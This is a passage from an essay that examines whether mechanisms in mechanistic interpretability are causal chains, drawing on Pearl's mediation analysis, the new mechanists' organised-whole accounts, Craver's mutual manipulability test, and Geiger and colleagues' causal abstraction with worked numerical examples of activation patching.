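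*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) contains formulas that allow two ways of dividing the 9 without a remainder. We can write it as 2 + 7, which credits the 4 to the path through Z, or as 6 + 3, which credits it to the direct path. The equations give no reason to prefer either. Pearl instead uses 7 and 3 to answer different questions about Z. If Z could not respond to X, Y would lose 7 of its 9 points, so mediation is necessary for those 7. If only Z responded to X, Y would gain 3 points, so mediation is sufficient for those 3.

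The difference can matter a lot in practice. In Pearl's invented data for the student example, the programme raises the pass rate from 24 to 70 per cent and the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40 to 75 per cent. If homework had stayed at its old level, the programme would have raised the pass rate by 32 points instead of 46, so about 30 per cent of the gain depends on the increase in homework. But the extra homework without the programme would have raised the pass rate by only 3.5 points, less than 8 per cent of the gain. A school that tried to save money by encouraging homework without running the programme would therefore get far less than 30 per cent of the gain.

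Paths can also have opposing effects. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger discusses a case from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects were equal in size, the pills would not change the overall risk, even though each path would still have an effect. Weinberger builds on Pearl's idea of a path-specific effect, which is roughly the change in the outcome if the cause acted only along a chosen path.

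These tools give a researcher good reason to talk about paths, but they also show that a path leaves out information. Someone who names X → Z → Y as the mechanism and correctly measures its effect as 3 still has not said how Y depends on X and Z together. The equation for Y specifies this dependence, and it counts as a mechanism in Pearl's stricter sense.

### Patching as an indirect effect

Interpretability researchers took their indirect effect from this work. The formula in Mueller and colleagues subtracts the patched run from the ordinary run, but the caption to their illustration does the reverse. The caption's order is better, because it matches Pearl's definitions and makes the effect positive when the patch raises the quantity of interest, m:

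IE = m(do(V = v′) | X = x) − m(V = v | X = x).

In the example of "The key" and "The keys", the indirect effect is then −0.4 instead of 0.4.

The direction of the patch also changes the measured effect. In the system with the term 4XZ, an experimenter who takes Z's value from the run with X = 1 and puts it into the run with X = 0 gets an indirect effect of 3. If she patches in the opposite direction, Y falls from 9 to 2, an effect of −7. Both numbers are correct, but a paper that reports only one could make the same component look minor or dominant, depending on which one it reports.

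The match with Pearl also requires the patched-in value, v′, to come from another input. Ablation may instead give the component a value that no input would produce. The result still shows that the output depends on the component, but it isn't the natural indirect effect of any change to the input.

### What rerunning a network makes possible

Outside AI, natural effects are very hard to measure. Robins and colleagues give the example of a trial in which a programme gets smokers to quit, and quitting lowers the risk of both high blood pressure and heart attacks. A researcher may want to know how much of the benefit to the heart does not come through blood pressure. To measure this directly, she would need to see how a person's heart does when they quit but keep the blood pressure they would have had if they had gone on smoking. She can learn what that blood pressure would have been only by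 letting the person go on smoking, and then she can't also observe what would have happened if the same person had quit.

Robins and colleagues call such a quantity "cross-world", and no experiment that sets smoking and blood pressure can produce it. Pearl agrees, since "there is no way to rerun history". He reports that researchers neglected natural effects for nine years after Robins and Greenland pointed out the problem in 1992. Researchers returned to natural effects when Pearl showed how to estimate them from ordinary data on certain assumptions. But one of those assumptions is about how outcomes in different worlds relate, so no experimental design can guarantee that it holds.

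Robins and colleagues prefer to split the cause into parts. In one of their examples, people who join a trial of a drug for river blindness also get access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. People outside the trial have no such clinic and choose for themselves whether to buy the drug. To learn what the clinic contributes, an experimenter could open one to people outside the trial and tell them about it only after they had decided whether to buy the drug. This would measure the direct effect without comparing worlds, provided that joining the trial divides into parts that act along different paths.

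An experimenter can rerun a neural network on the same case under different conditions. She runs the model on x, stores the value of Z, runs it on x′ and overwrites Z with the stored value. The output is Y(x′, Z(x)) for that individual case, which no clinical trial can observe, and she needs no assumption about hidden common causes to get it. She can also split the cause by feeding one component the values from one text and the other components the values from another. Rerunning therefore makes these quantities measurable, but even an exact measurement may tell us little about how the model normally works, because the spliced run may put the network into a state that no real text would produce.

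Another limit is that trial data may not establish whether a treatment caused a particular person's outcome. In *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) imagine a trial showing that a medicine raises children's chance of good health from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. If the medicine helps two children in three and harms the rest, it certainly helped Ann. But the trial result is also compatible with a medicine that helps one child in three and does nothing for the others. In that case, half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, so the chance that it helped Ann is one half. The trial therefore shows only that the probability that the medicine helped her is between 0.5 and 1.

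Following the chain from the medicine to Ann's recovery raises the lower bound from 0.5 to only 0.58, even with arbitrarily many intermediate steps, all alike. Dawid and colleagues derive this result under ideal conditions, in which everything passes along a single chain, researchers know the probabilities at every link, and each intermediate step turned out for Ann as it should if the medicine was working.

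Their arithmetic for five steps shows why. An overall effect of one third requires an effect of about 0.8 at each step, since 0.8 to the fifth power is about a third. With an effect of 0.8, the probability that one step caused the next is at least 0.89. All five links must hold, so the probability for the whole chain is only guaranteed to be at least about 0.56, which is 0.89 to the fifth power. Dividing the process into more steps makes each link more certain but also adds links that might have failed.

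In Ann's case, the highest probability of causation that any chain can give is two thirds. A chain gives this probability if, for example, she could not have got the medicine without a prescription, and the medicine cures anyone who would otherwise be sick. Evidence against causation can be much stronger. If an earlier step is necessary for a later one, and the earlier step occurred but the later one didn't, the chain is broken and the probability is 0.

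This result should worry anyone who relies on tracing a chain to establish that X caused Y, as historians and social scientists often do. A researcher with a network can instead run the model again with a different X and everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. If the software picks words at random, she must fix the random draws or compare the probabilities. She must also specify the alternative to X, because the answer may depend on it. She then gets a definite answer about the single case without knowing any of the steps in between. She needs the intermediate variables only to explain how X made the difference.

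### Can one equation change on its own?

All of this assumes that an experimenter can replace one equation and leave the others alone. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that this is impossible in many real systems, such as a toaster. Heat expands a sensor, which closes a circuit and releases a lever, and the lever pushes up the rack and breaks the circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but bolts hold the two together, so nothing can move the rack without moving the lever. Cartwright thinks that adding the bolts to the list of causes would confuse the causes at work inside a toaster with the reasons it works as it does.

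She also objects to modularity on the grounds that whether C causes E should depend on how C and E are related, not on whether C has a special cause of its own that an experimenter could use to vary it. If causation did require such a cause, either it would be impossible to build a bomb that nobody could defuse, or the events inside such a bomb would not be causes and effects, and neither seems believable.

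Cartwright names Pearl among her opponents, along with James Woodward and Daniel Hausman. Woodward explains causation by what would happen under interventions, and modularity fits naturally into such an account. If no intervention could change one of two supposed mechanisms without changing the other, it would be hard to say why they were two and not one. *The Manipulated Mechanism* (Goodman-Wilson 2011), a dissertation that develops an interventionist account of mechanisms, defends modularity as the claim that we must be able to manipulate each component independently.

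Goodman-Wilson points out that scientists often create the independence they need through experiments. Before a neuron fires, the voltage across its membrane and the current through it affect each other in feedback loops. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage fixed, as the do-operator does to a variable in a causal model. This broke the loops for long enough to take measurements.

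Cartwright later made a similar argument about a carburettor, in which the shape of one chamber determines several causal relations. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one of them changes the others too. Pearl replies that an intervention need not touch the chamber, because it overrides an equation without altering the constants in it. Two falling objects both accelerate at g, and although nobody can change g for only one of them, someone can grab one and stop it while the other keeps falling. Similarly, an engineer can fit a flow regulator to one tube of the carburettor without reshaping the chamber.

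This seems a good answer to the carburettor but not to the toaster, since anyone who grabs the rack also stops the lever. For such cases Pearl replies instead that replacing an equation is a symbolic operation, which may not be physically possible. Governments can't abolish smoking, but it still makes sense to talk about its effect on cancer, and researchers can sometimes infer that effect from experiments that are feasible, such as a ban on cigarette advertising. That's true, but it weakens the link between mechanisms and experiments. If nobody can move the rack alone, the claim that the lever and the rack have separate equations needs some support other than a test.

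An experimenter can overwrite any number in a neural network's computation graph, and the software will carry out all the later operations exactly as before. At this level modularity holds almost by definition, and even the carburettor problem disappears. If the experimenter patches a transformer layer's output at one position in a text, she overrides the equation for that position and leaves the others intact, much as someone does by grabbing one of the falling objects. Retraining the model is more like reshaping the chamber. The layer uses the same parameters at every position, so changing one parameter changes the equations for all positions.

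But modularity at this level is not very useful, because every addition and multiplication in the network is a mechanism in Pearl's sense, and the developers already know all of them. Researchers want mechanisms that relate variables like "the subject is plural", and those aren't guaranteed to be modular.

Suppose a researcher measures two features as weighted sums of activations, along unit-length directions 60 degrees apart. If she pushes the activations one unit along one direction, that feature's reading rises by 1 and the other's rises by 0.5. She could choose a different push that leaves the other reading unchanged. But sparse autoencoders usually have more features than the network has neurons at that point. If all the readings are weighted sums, some must depend on the rest, and she can't change one of those without changing another reading. They are like the rack and the lever. A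 researcher has to test whether a proposed set of variables avoids this problem.

### How far Pearl supports the survey

Mueller and colleagues are wrong about Pearl's definition. For Pearl, a mechanism is what a single structural equation represents, and a causal chain contains several mechanisms. Mueller and colleagues are right that people who study mediation, including Pearl, often use the word for whatever connects a cause to its effect. The citation to Pearl is therefore more justified than the one to Salmon, who used the word for individual processes and interactions, but it supports a loose usage, not a definition.

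A defender of the survey could try to derive the loose usage from the strict one, but the argument leads to a whole graph, not a chain. Pearl allows the function in an equation to contain "millions of unobserved subprocesses", so if a model has only two variables, the input X and the output Y, the mechanism behind the equation for Y is everything that happens between them. This reasoning is fair and probably explains how the two uses coexist. In a transformer, however, everything between the input and the output includes many paths that divide and rejoin.

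Pearl requires more than even a whole graph. The systems Y = 2X + 3Z and Y = 2X + 3Z + 4XZ, with Z = X in both, have the same arrows, but raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 5 in the first and by 9 in the second. For an algorithm to be a causal model in Pearl's sense, a researcher must give the equations as well as the graph.

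## Can a mechanism be an organised whole instead of a chain?

When biologists explain how a cell makes proteins, they describe the parts, what each part does and how the parts are organised. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists have modelled their definitions of mechanism on such explanations. They started from what Salmon called constitutive explanation, which he had distinguished but hardly developed. For them a mechanism is an organised whole, and a chain is only one way to organise it.

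### What the definitions require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes the main definitions. In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces that behaviour through the interaction of parts "according to direct causal laws". He also required the parts to be real apart from their place in the mechanism, so that someone could in principle remove a part and study it elsewhere. In 2002 he replaced the laws with generalisations about how a change in one part changes another.

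Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes "from start or set-up to termination conditions". An entity is a thing, such as a neuron, and an activity is what it does, such as firing. Of the well-known definitions, this one comes closest to describing a chain, because it gives a mechanism a beginning and an end. But it doesn't require the activities in between to happen one after another.

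William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations, and their organisation. Their definition does not mention a beginning or an end.

These definitions disagree about some cases. Machamer, Darden and Craver require regular changes, so their definition excludes a process that happens only once. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's may exclude a process that serves no purpose. Glennan and others later proposed a minimal definition that drops both conditions: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions "are organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon".

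Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and muscles contract. They say that each thing the worm does, such as backing away or laying eggs, has a mechanism with its own set of parts, but that neither the worm nor its nervous system has a mechanism as such. By the same reasoning, a language model has mechanisms for the things it does, but no single mechanism for the whole model. Mueller and colleagues come close to this view when they tie an algorithm to one task.

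All these accounts mention organisation, which the new mechanists contrast with simple addition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a sandpile with a clock. The pile's mass is the sum of its grains' masses, so swapping two grains doesn't change it, but swapping two parts of a clock will probably stop the clock.

James Woodward's account, also from 2002, is the easiest to compare with Pearl's, because he states it in terms of interventions. Woodward doesn't define the mechanism itself. He gives four conditions that an acceptable model of a mechanism has to meet:

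- it describes an organised set of parts;
- the rule that describes each part's behaviour continues to hold under interventions;
- someone could change each of these rules without changing the others;
- the model lets us see how the overall output would change if someone changed a part or its input.

The third condition is the modularity that Cartwright attacks, and the minimal definition omits it. A model of the chain X → A → Y, with A = X and Y = 3A, can meet all four conditions, and so can a model with ten paths that divide and rejoin. The new mechanists deny that every mechanism is a chain, but they can all accept that some are.

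### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

The worm has many parts that do nothing to help it back away. Craver called the relation between a behaviour and the parts that do contribute "constitutive relevance", and in 2007 he proposed a test for it, which he called mutual manipulability. Something is a component of the mechanism if

- it is part of the system that shows the behaviour,
- some intervention on what it does changes the behaviour of the whole, and
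- some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes what it does.

Neuroscientists do experiments in both directions. They may destroy a worm's touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still backs away when touched, or stimulate it and see whether the worm backs away without a touch. They also tap the worm's head and record from the neuron while the worm moves. A part that passes the test in both directions counts as a component, and a part that fails in both is ruled out. If a part passes in only one direction, the test is inconclusive.

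Interpretability researchers do both kinds of experiment. They patch an attention head and check whether this changes how strongly the model predicts "is" over "are". They also run the model on "The key" and "The keys" and check whether the head's output changes. If both change, the head is part of the mechanism for grammatical agreement by Craver's test.

### Nobody can touch the whole alone

Craver took his notion of an intervention from Woodward. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that this makes the test impossible to pass. An ideal intervention on X to learn whether X affects Y must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Otherwise, a change in Y might not be due to X.

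Their example is the movement of a mimosa plant when someone touches its leaves. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and the tissue collapses. The movement consists of these events, so it can't change unless at least one of them changes. Suppose that an experimenter changes the movement and the release of potassium changes too. There are three ways to draw the arrows:

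- the intervention changes the movement, which then changes the potassium;
- it changes the potassium, which then changes the movement;
- it changes both, by separate routes.

The first two ways treat a whole and its part as cause and effect. Most new mechanists reject this, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis, who pointed out that saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say its first half. The third breaks Woodward's rule, because the intervention reaches the potassium by a route that bypasses the movement. The touch is then a common cause of the movement and the potassium release, and every other way of making the plant move has the same problem. So nobody can carry out the third step of Craver's test on a mimosa or anything else.

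Baumgartner and Gebharter read mutual manipulability as both necessary and sufficient, and conclude that on Craver's account no mechanism has any components. Craver and colleagues reply that he offered it only as a sufficient condition. They are right about the wording, but the test still fails, because a sufficient condition that nothing can meet can't identify any components.

Bert Leuridan accepts the first two arrows and treats constitutive relevance as causation in both directions at once. This is consistent, but it implies that every mechanism contains instantaneous causal loops between the whole and its parts, and few philosophers have followed him. Baumgartner and Gebharter prefer to require that an effect come later than its cause, so that a part and the whole it belongs to can't count as cause and effect. On their amended theory, mutual manipulability alone no longer shows that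 something is a component, so they need a new source of evidence. They suggest checking whether interventions on the whole are "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. If a part passes Craver's test and interventions on the whole are fat-handed, the best explanation is that the part belongs to the mechanism.

### From whole and part to input and output

Craver and colleagues answer that experimenters never intervened on the whole in the first place. A scientist who taps the worm's head intervenes on the input to the behaviour. The worm's backing away is the output, and the behaviour is the entire transition from one to the other. They restate the experiments accordingly. The scientist can

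- supply the input while suppressing the part, and see whether the output changes;
- stimulate the part, and see whether the output follows;
- supply the input, and record what the part does while the output occurs.

None of the causal relations in these experiments holds between a whole and its part. If all three experiments succeed, the part lies causally between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues propose that constitutive relevance consists in this "causal betweenness".

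They add a condition they call matching. The part must do the same kind of thing, over an overlapping range of values, whether the experimenter or the input drives it. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, but an experimenter makes it fire steadily at 80 spikes a second, and the worm turns. She has shown that the neuron can make the worm turn, but not that it does so when the worm is touched. Similarly, strong enough stimulation can kill the neuron, which brushing the worm with a hair could not do.

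Researchers who study networks could use this condition unchanged. If a head's output stays between 0 and 2 on ordinary sentences, and the model switches its verb only when an experimenter sets the output to 50, the experimenter learns little about how the model normally chooses verbs. Patching in a value from another ordinary sentence usually meets the condition for the head itself, but setting the output to zero may not.

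The reply makes the organised whole much more like a chain than the definitions suggested. Craver and colleagues describe what happens between input and output as "a temporally sequenced causal chain of events" and, citing Pearl, say constitutive relevance amounts to a kind of causal mediation. But they add that the stages may look more like "a rope of densely entwined fibers", with branches, joins and backup routes, and that the same part may act at several stages, as the heart does in circulation. So a part must lie on some causal path from input to output, and a mechanism usually consists of many such paths.

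Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed a similar account and accepted that it makes some relations between levels causal. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reject Craver and colleagues' claim that the new test keeps the spirit of mutual manipulability. They say Craver originally wanted to explain constitution as a non-causal relation and to separate components from everything else. They seem right about the first aim. Craver and colleagues can still say that the neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing away and not a cause of it, but a scientist using the new test decides which parts to include by asking only causal questions.

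Betweenness also doesn't determine how finely to divide the system. A transformer's complete output at layer 10 lies between the model's input and final output for every behaviour, so it always satisfies this criterion. A researcher must look for smaller parts to learn anything about grammatical agreement, and many of the parts she might choose are not distinct from one another.

### Features, neurons and sums

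Suppose that a feature f is the sum of two neurons' activations, f = n1 + n2, and that on some text n1 is 1 and n2 is 3, so f is 4. If an experimenter raises n1 to 3 and leaves n2 alone, f rises to 6. Because f is just the sum of the two activations, its rise is the rise in n1 described another way, not an effect of it, although it may look like one. And nobody can set f to 6 without changing n1 or n2. The potassium and the mimosa's movement are related in the same way.

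This has practical consequences. Suppose that the next layer computes y = 2n1 + n2, which is 5 at the start. An experimenter who wants to set f to 6 could choose any of these:

| n1 | n2 | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The effect of setting f to 6 therefore has no definite size until she says how she set it. If the next layer computed y = 3f instead, y would be 18 in every row, so how she set f wouldn't matter. A feature behaves like a proper variable for a given task when the later computation depends on the neurons only through that feature.

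Mediation analysis also goes wrong if someone draws n1 → f → y and treats f as a separate link. To measure the effect of n1 that doesn't pass through f, she would raise n1 from 1 to 3 while holding f at 4, which forces n2 down from 3 to 1. With y = 2n1 + n2, y rises from 5 to 7, and she might report a direct effect of 2. But the rise in n1 added 4, and the unintended fall in n2 took away 2.

An experimenter can make f a separate variable by running the activations through a sparse autoencoder and giving the later layers its reconstruction instead of the original activations. The software now computes f from the neurons, stores it, and uses it in all later computation. In this altered network, n1 does cause f, and she can set f to 6 without changing either neuron. But the altered network has an extra stage, so she needs evidence that the original network behaves the same way.

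The residual stream raises the same problem, because each layer's state is the sum of everything the components have added so far. Suppose the stream holds a single number. The token starts it at 1, an attention head always adds 2, and an MLP then adds the stream's current value, 3, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Nobody can change this sum without changing at least one of its terms. The software does store the total separately, so an experimenter can overwrite it with 8. But this intervenes only on what the later layers read. The three contributions are still 1, 2 and 3, so the stored number is no longer their sum.

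This explains why two common ways of measuring a component's importance can disagree. The attention head's share of the final 6 is 2. If the experimenter removes the head, the stream holds only 1 when it reaches the MLP, the MLP adds 1, and the total falls to 2. The head's causal effect is therefore 4, because removing it also reduces the MLP's output by 2. A paper that calls either figure the head's "contribution" should specify which one it means.

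By the new mechanists' standards, the organisation is in how each component works out what to add, because the order of the components can change the amounts. If the MLP came first, it would add 1 to the token's 1, the head would add 2, and the total would be 4 instead of 6. The addition itself is not organisation, since 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 in any order, just as the order of the grains doesn't matter in the sandpile.

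### When causes run in a circle

Feedback seems to be another problem for chains. The temperature of a room affects its thermostat, and the thermostat, through the heater, affects the temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms calls it a common mistake to think of mechanisms as linear, since many contain cycles and some keep a system at an equilibrium that looks static from outside. Most interpretability researchers define a causal graph so that its arrows can't form a loop.

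Craver and colleagues give the usual reply, that feedback happens over time. The temperature at 8:00 affects the heater at 8:01, which affects the temperature at 8:02. If we give each variable a separate copy for each moment, the loop becomes a longer graph without loops.

When a transformer generates text, each pass runs forward from the first layer to the last, with no loops. The model then picks a token, the software adds it to the text, and the next pass takes the longer text as input. A model that has written "1." at the start of a list will probably write "2." later, because its own output has become part of its input. We could draw this as a loop between the model's activations and the text, or unroll it into the sequence pass 1, token 1, pass 2, token 2 and so on.

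Unrolling removes the loop but doesn't leave a chain, because each new token depends directly on all the earlier ones. The first token affects the third both directly and through the second. It affects the fourth by four routes, and the number doubles with each further token, reaching 256 by the tenth. This counts only routes between tokens, not those inside the model.

The unrolled graph can also hide what a researcher wants to explain. Models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence because each repetition makes the next one more likely. An unrolled graph of 500 tokens would contain all the causes, but the explanation is that the same arrangement recurs at every step, and a diagram with a loop shows this more clearly. *Unboxing the Black Box* adopts Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism, which allows cycles, but then defines a circuit as a graph without cycles. This definition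 of a circuit works for a single forward pass but leaves out mechanisms that need several.

Researchers can also keep the loop, because some structural causal models allow cycles. Take the equations

X = 1 + 0.5Y
Y = 0.5X

Each variable is a direct cause of the other. Solved together, the equations give X = 4/3 and Y = 2/3. Interventions work as before, so if an experimenter sets Y to 0, that value replaces the second equation and X falls to 1. The cyclic model describes the state in which the system settles. Unrolling it from a start at zero shows how the system gets there, with X taking the values 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on as it approaches 4/3.

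Cyclic models need more care, however. The equations X = 1 + Y and Y = X have no solution, while X = Y and Y = X have infinitely many. A graph without loops can't fail in either way, because each variable is computed from variables whose values are already set. This is a good technical reason to keep loops out of a model when possible, but it has no bearing on what a mechanism is.

### Routes and what travels along them

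The philosopher Lauren Ross (2021) distinguishes mechanisms from causal pathways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pathway shows the routes along which influence can travel in a system, and in which directions. The same routes may serve many behaviours, and a description of them need not include the actual interactions behind any one behaviour. A mechanism, by contrast, is always a mechanism for something in particular.

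The architecture of a transformer is a pathway in this sense. In a model that writes from left to right, information at the word "keys" can reach the position of the verb through any attention head in any layer, and nothing at the verb can affect "keys". This is true of every sentence, so we can't learn from the architecture which heads carry the plural in "The keys" or what they do with it. The chain "input → layer 10 → output" is also part of this pathway.

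What Mueller and colleagues call a mechanism falls somewhere between a pathway and a mechanism in Ross's sense. A chain "from cause X to effect Y" is more specific than a map because it concerns a particular cause and effect. But someone can list the links in a chain without saying what happens at any of them, so the list gives little more than the route. In Ross's vocabulary, a researcher who has traced such a route could report a pathway, which is useful to know, without claiming to have found the mechanism.

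### How to divide a network into parts

Several philosophers who write about AI have adopted the organised-whole view. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) were among the first to apply it to interpretability. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026), they argue that as AI systems grow more complex, researchers should study them the way biologists study organisms, by looking at how they are organised to do what they do.

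Rabiza follows them and adds a procedure taken mostly from Bechtel. Researchers first break the behaviour down into simpler operations and the system into parts (decomposition), then work out which part performs which operation (localisation). Sometimes they also put the parts back together in a working model (recomposition). Rabiza notes that the result can be linear but can also include forks, joins and cycles.

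His best example is a study of curve detection by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They sorted the neurons in the first five layers of an image classifier into families, and used the connections to work out how simple line detectors combine into detectors for early curves and then for full curves. They then took a blank network, set its weights by hand to copy this design, and tested it on the same artificial images as the original. The hand-built curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did. This is a more direct test of organisation than most studies offer, because a list of the right neurons would not have been enough to build the detectors. The experiment shows that the design is sufficient for curve detection, while the evidence that the original network uses it comes from that network's connections.

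Rabiza also considers the objection that a neural network is not a mechanism. On a strict reading of the new mechanists, an explanation must cover all the relevant parts, including physical ones, but a network is a piece of mathematics that many different machines could run. He sensibly answers that an explanation of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out the physical details on purpose.

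Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, combine Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms with Woodward's interventions. They point out that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless for explaining what it does in a given case. They call circuits "chains of operations" that convert some features into others, and in the next paragraph define them as subgraphs of the computation graph. They don't seem to see any tension between these descriptions, and there is none if "chain" is only a loose word for a subgraph.

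Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Millière and Buckner, like Rabiza, want researchers to look for patterns across neurons instead of treating single neurons as the parts of a mechanism. Millière and Buckner favour interventions that edit such a pattern and leave other activity unchanged.

It is less clear which patterns to choose. Rabiza describes how Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to divide a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The experimenters choose the number of features, and a larger number tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Many researchers see this splitting as a sign that the method has not yet found the network's true features.

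Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one of these levels contains the real mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism, but researchers who ask how neurons fire treat it as a mechanism with ion channels as parts. Williams and colleagues think that researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different divisions.

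The comparison with biology supports them only up to a point. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so one description fits inside the other and both can be right. Two sets of features from the same layer may instead cut across each other. We could describe the neurons in the earlier example by their activations, 1 and 3, or by their sum and difference, 4 and −2. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so they contain the same information, but neither consists of parts of the other. Williams and colleagues also allow for cross-cutting descriptions, but the choice between them depends on the network as well as on the purpose of the research. If the next layer computes y = 3(n1 + n2), it uses only the sum, so a researcher who describes the layer by its sum and difference can ignore the difference when she explains y. She can check by intervening that only the sum affects y.

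## How does a task-specific causal graph make a claim about an algorithm precise?

Suppose a language model can add three numbers, and a researcher claims that it adds the first two numbers first. "First" might mean that the model computes their sum in an earlier layer, or only that the two numbers affect the answer through their sum. She also hasn't said how large the numbers may be, where in the network the sum is, or whether the model uses the sum after computing it. Two people could accept her claim and still expect different results from the same experiment.

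To turn the claim into a task-specific causal graph, she has to state

- the task and its inputs, for example all sums a + b + c of whole numbers from 1 to 10;
- the variables, here a, b, c, an intermediate sum S and the output O;
- the arrows, which run from a and b to S, and from S and c to O;
- the function at each variable, S = a + b and O = S + c;
- where each variable sits in the network, for example S in certain directions of the residual stream after layer 7.

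Without the functions, she would have only a diagram, not one of Pearl's structural causal models. No experiment on the network could provide evidence against her claim without the locations. She also makes a claim by drawing no arrow from a to O, which is that a has no effect on the answer except through S.

### Two ways to add three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used a sum like this to introduce a method for testing such claims. Consider two algorithms:

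S = a + b, then O = S + c
T = b + c, then O = a + T

The algorithms give the same answer for all values of a, b and c, so nobody can tell from ordinary inputs and outputs which one a network runs. They are still different algorithms, because they give different answers when someone intervenes partway through the computation.

The experimenter needs a base input, which the network is working on, and a source input, which supplies a replacement for the intermediate value. Let the base be (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source (4, 5, 7), which adds up to 16. S is 9 on the source, and putting 9 into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. T is 12 on the source, and putting 12 into the base calculation gives 1 + 12 = 13. The experimenter patches the network at the place where she thinks the intermediate sum is. If the network outputs 12, that supports the algorithm with S, while 13 supports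 the one with T. An output of 6 suggests that this place doesn't matter for the task, and an output of 16 suggests that it already holds the complete sum of the source.

She has to choose her inputs with care, because the two algorithms give the same result whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrated the method with the source (4, 5, 6), for which a and c both rise by 3 and both algorithms give 12, one as 9 + 3 and the other as 1 + 11. This doesn't affect their method, which requires a match on every pair of inputs, but it would mislead anyone who ran only that pair. A set of inputs in which only the middle number varied could not distinguish the two algorithms.

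Even the source (4, 5, 7) is not enough if the network might add a and c first, because (4 + 7) + 2 is also 13. The source (4, 6, 8) distinguishes all three pairings, giving 13 if the network adds a and b first, 15 if it adds b and c first, and 14 if it adds a and c first.

Researchers ask the same kind of question about tasks that look less like arithmetic, such as finding the month that comes six months after August. A model could add 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to 2, for February, or it could count around the year without ever representing 14. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tests algorithms for cyclic concepts by patching Llama, a language model from Meta, and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition.

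### The general definition

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define what it takes for an algorithm to match a network. They treat both as causal models, a detailed one, L, for the network and a simple one, H, for the algorithm. An alignment map connects them. For each variable X of the algorithm, it specifies

- a group of variables in the network, written Π_X, which doesn't overlap with the group for any other variable;
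- a rule, π_X, that converts the values in that group into a value of X.

The map may leave some of the network's variables out. Its rules together give a translation τ from complete states of the network to complete states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L under this map if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

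τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)),

where L_i is the network with the intervention in place, and Solve gives the values that all the variables then take.

The equation compares two procedures. In the first, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its final state into a state of the algorithm. In the second, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm, and let the algorithm run. If both procedures always lead to the same state, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

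Once the researcher has chosen a location for an intermediate variable S, she can find the rule that maps activations to values of S by running the network on each input. She records the activations at that location and the correct value of S. If the activations are (0.2, −1.1) on the input (4, 5, 7), that pattern stands for S = 9. If the same pattern also occurred on (1, 2, 3), where S is 3, it would have to stand for both values, and the alignment would fail before she had patched anything. A pattern that no input produces stands for no value of S, so the definition doesn't determine what should happen if she patched it in.

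Exact matches are rare in trained networks, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set D of pairs, each with a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[L(b; Π_X ← s) = H(b; X ← s)].

Here L(b; Π_X ← s) is the network's output on b when the group Π_X takes its values from s, H(b; X ← s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if not. IIA is the proportion of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. It is a weaker test than the definition because it compares only the outputs, not the variables in between. If the base and the source are always the same input, patching changes nothing, and IIA measures how often the algorithm gives the same answer as the unpatched network.

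Groups of neurons are often the wrong places to look. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of a tiny model that outputs 1 only if two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. Between input and output it has two neurons, approximately

n1 = 0.94x1 + 0.34x2
n2 = −0.34x1 + 0.94x2

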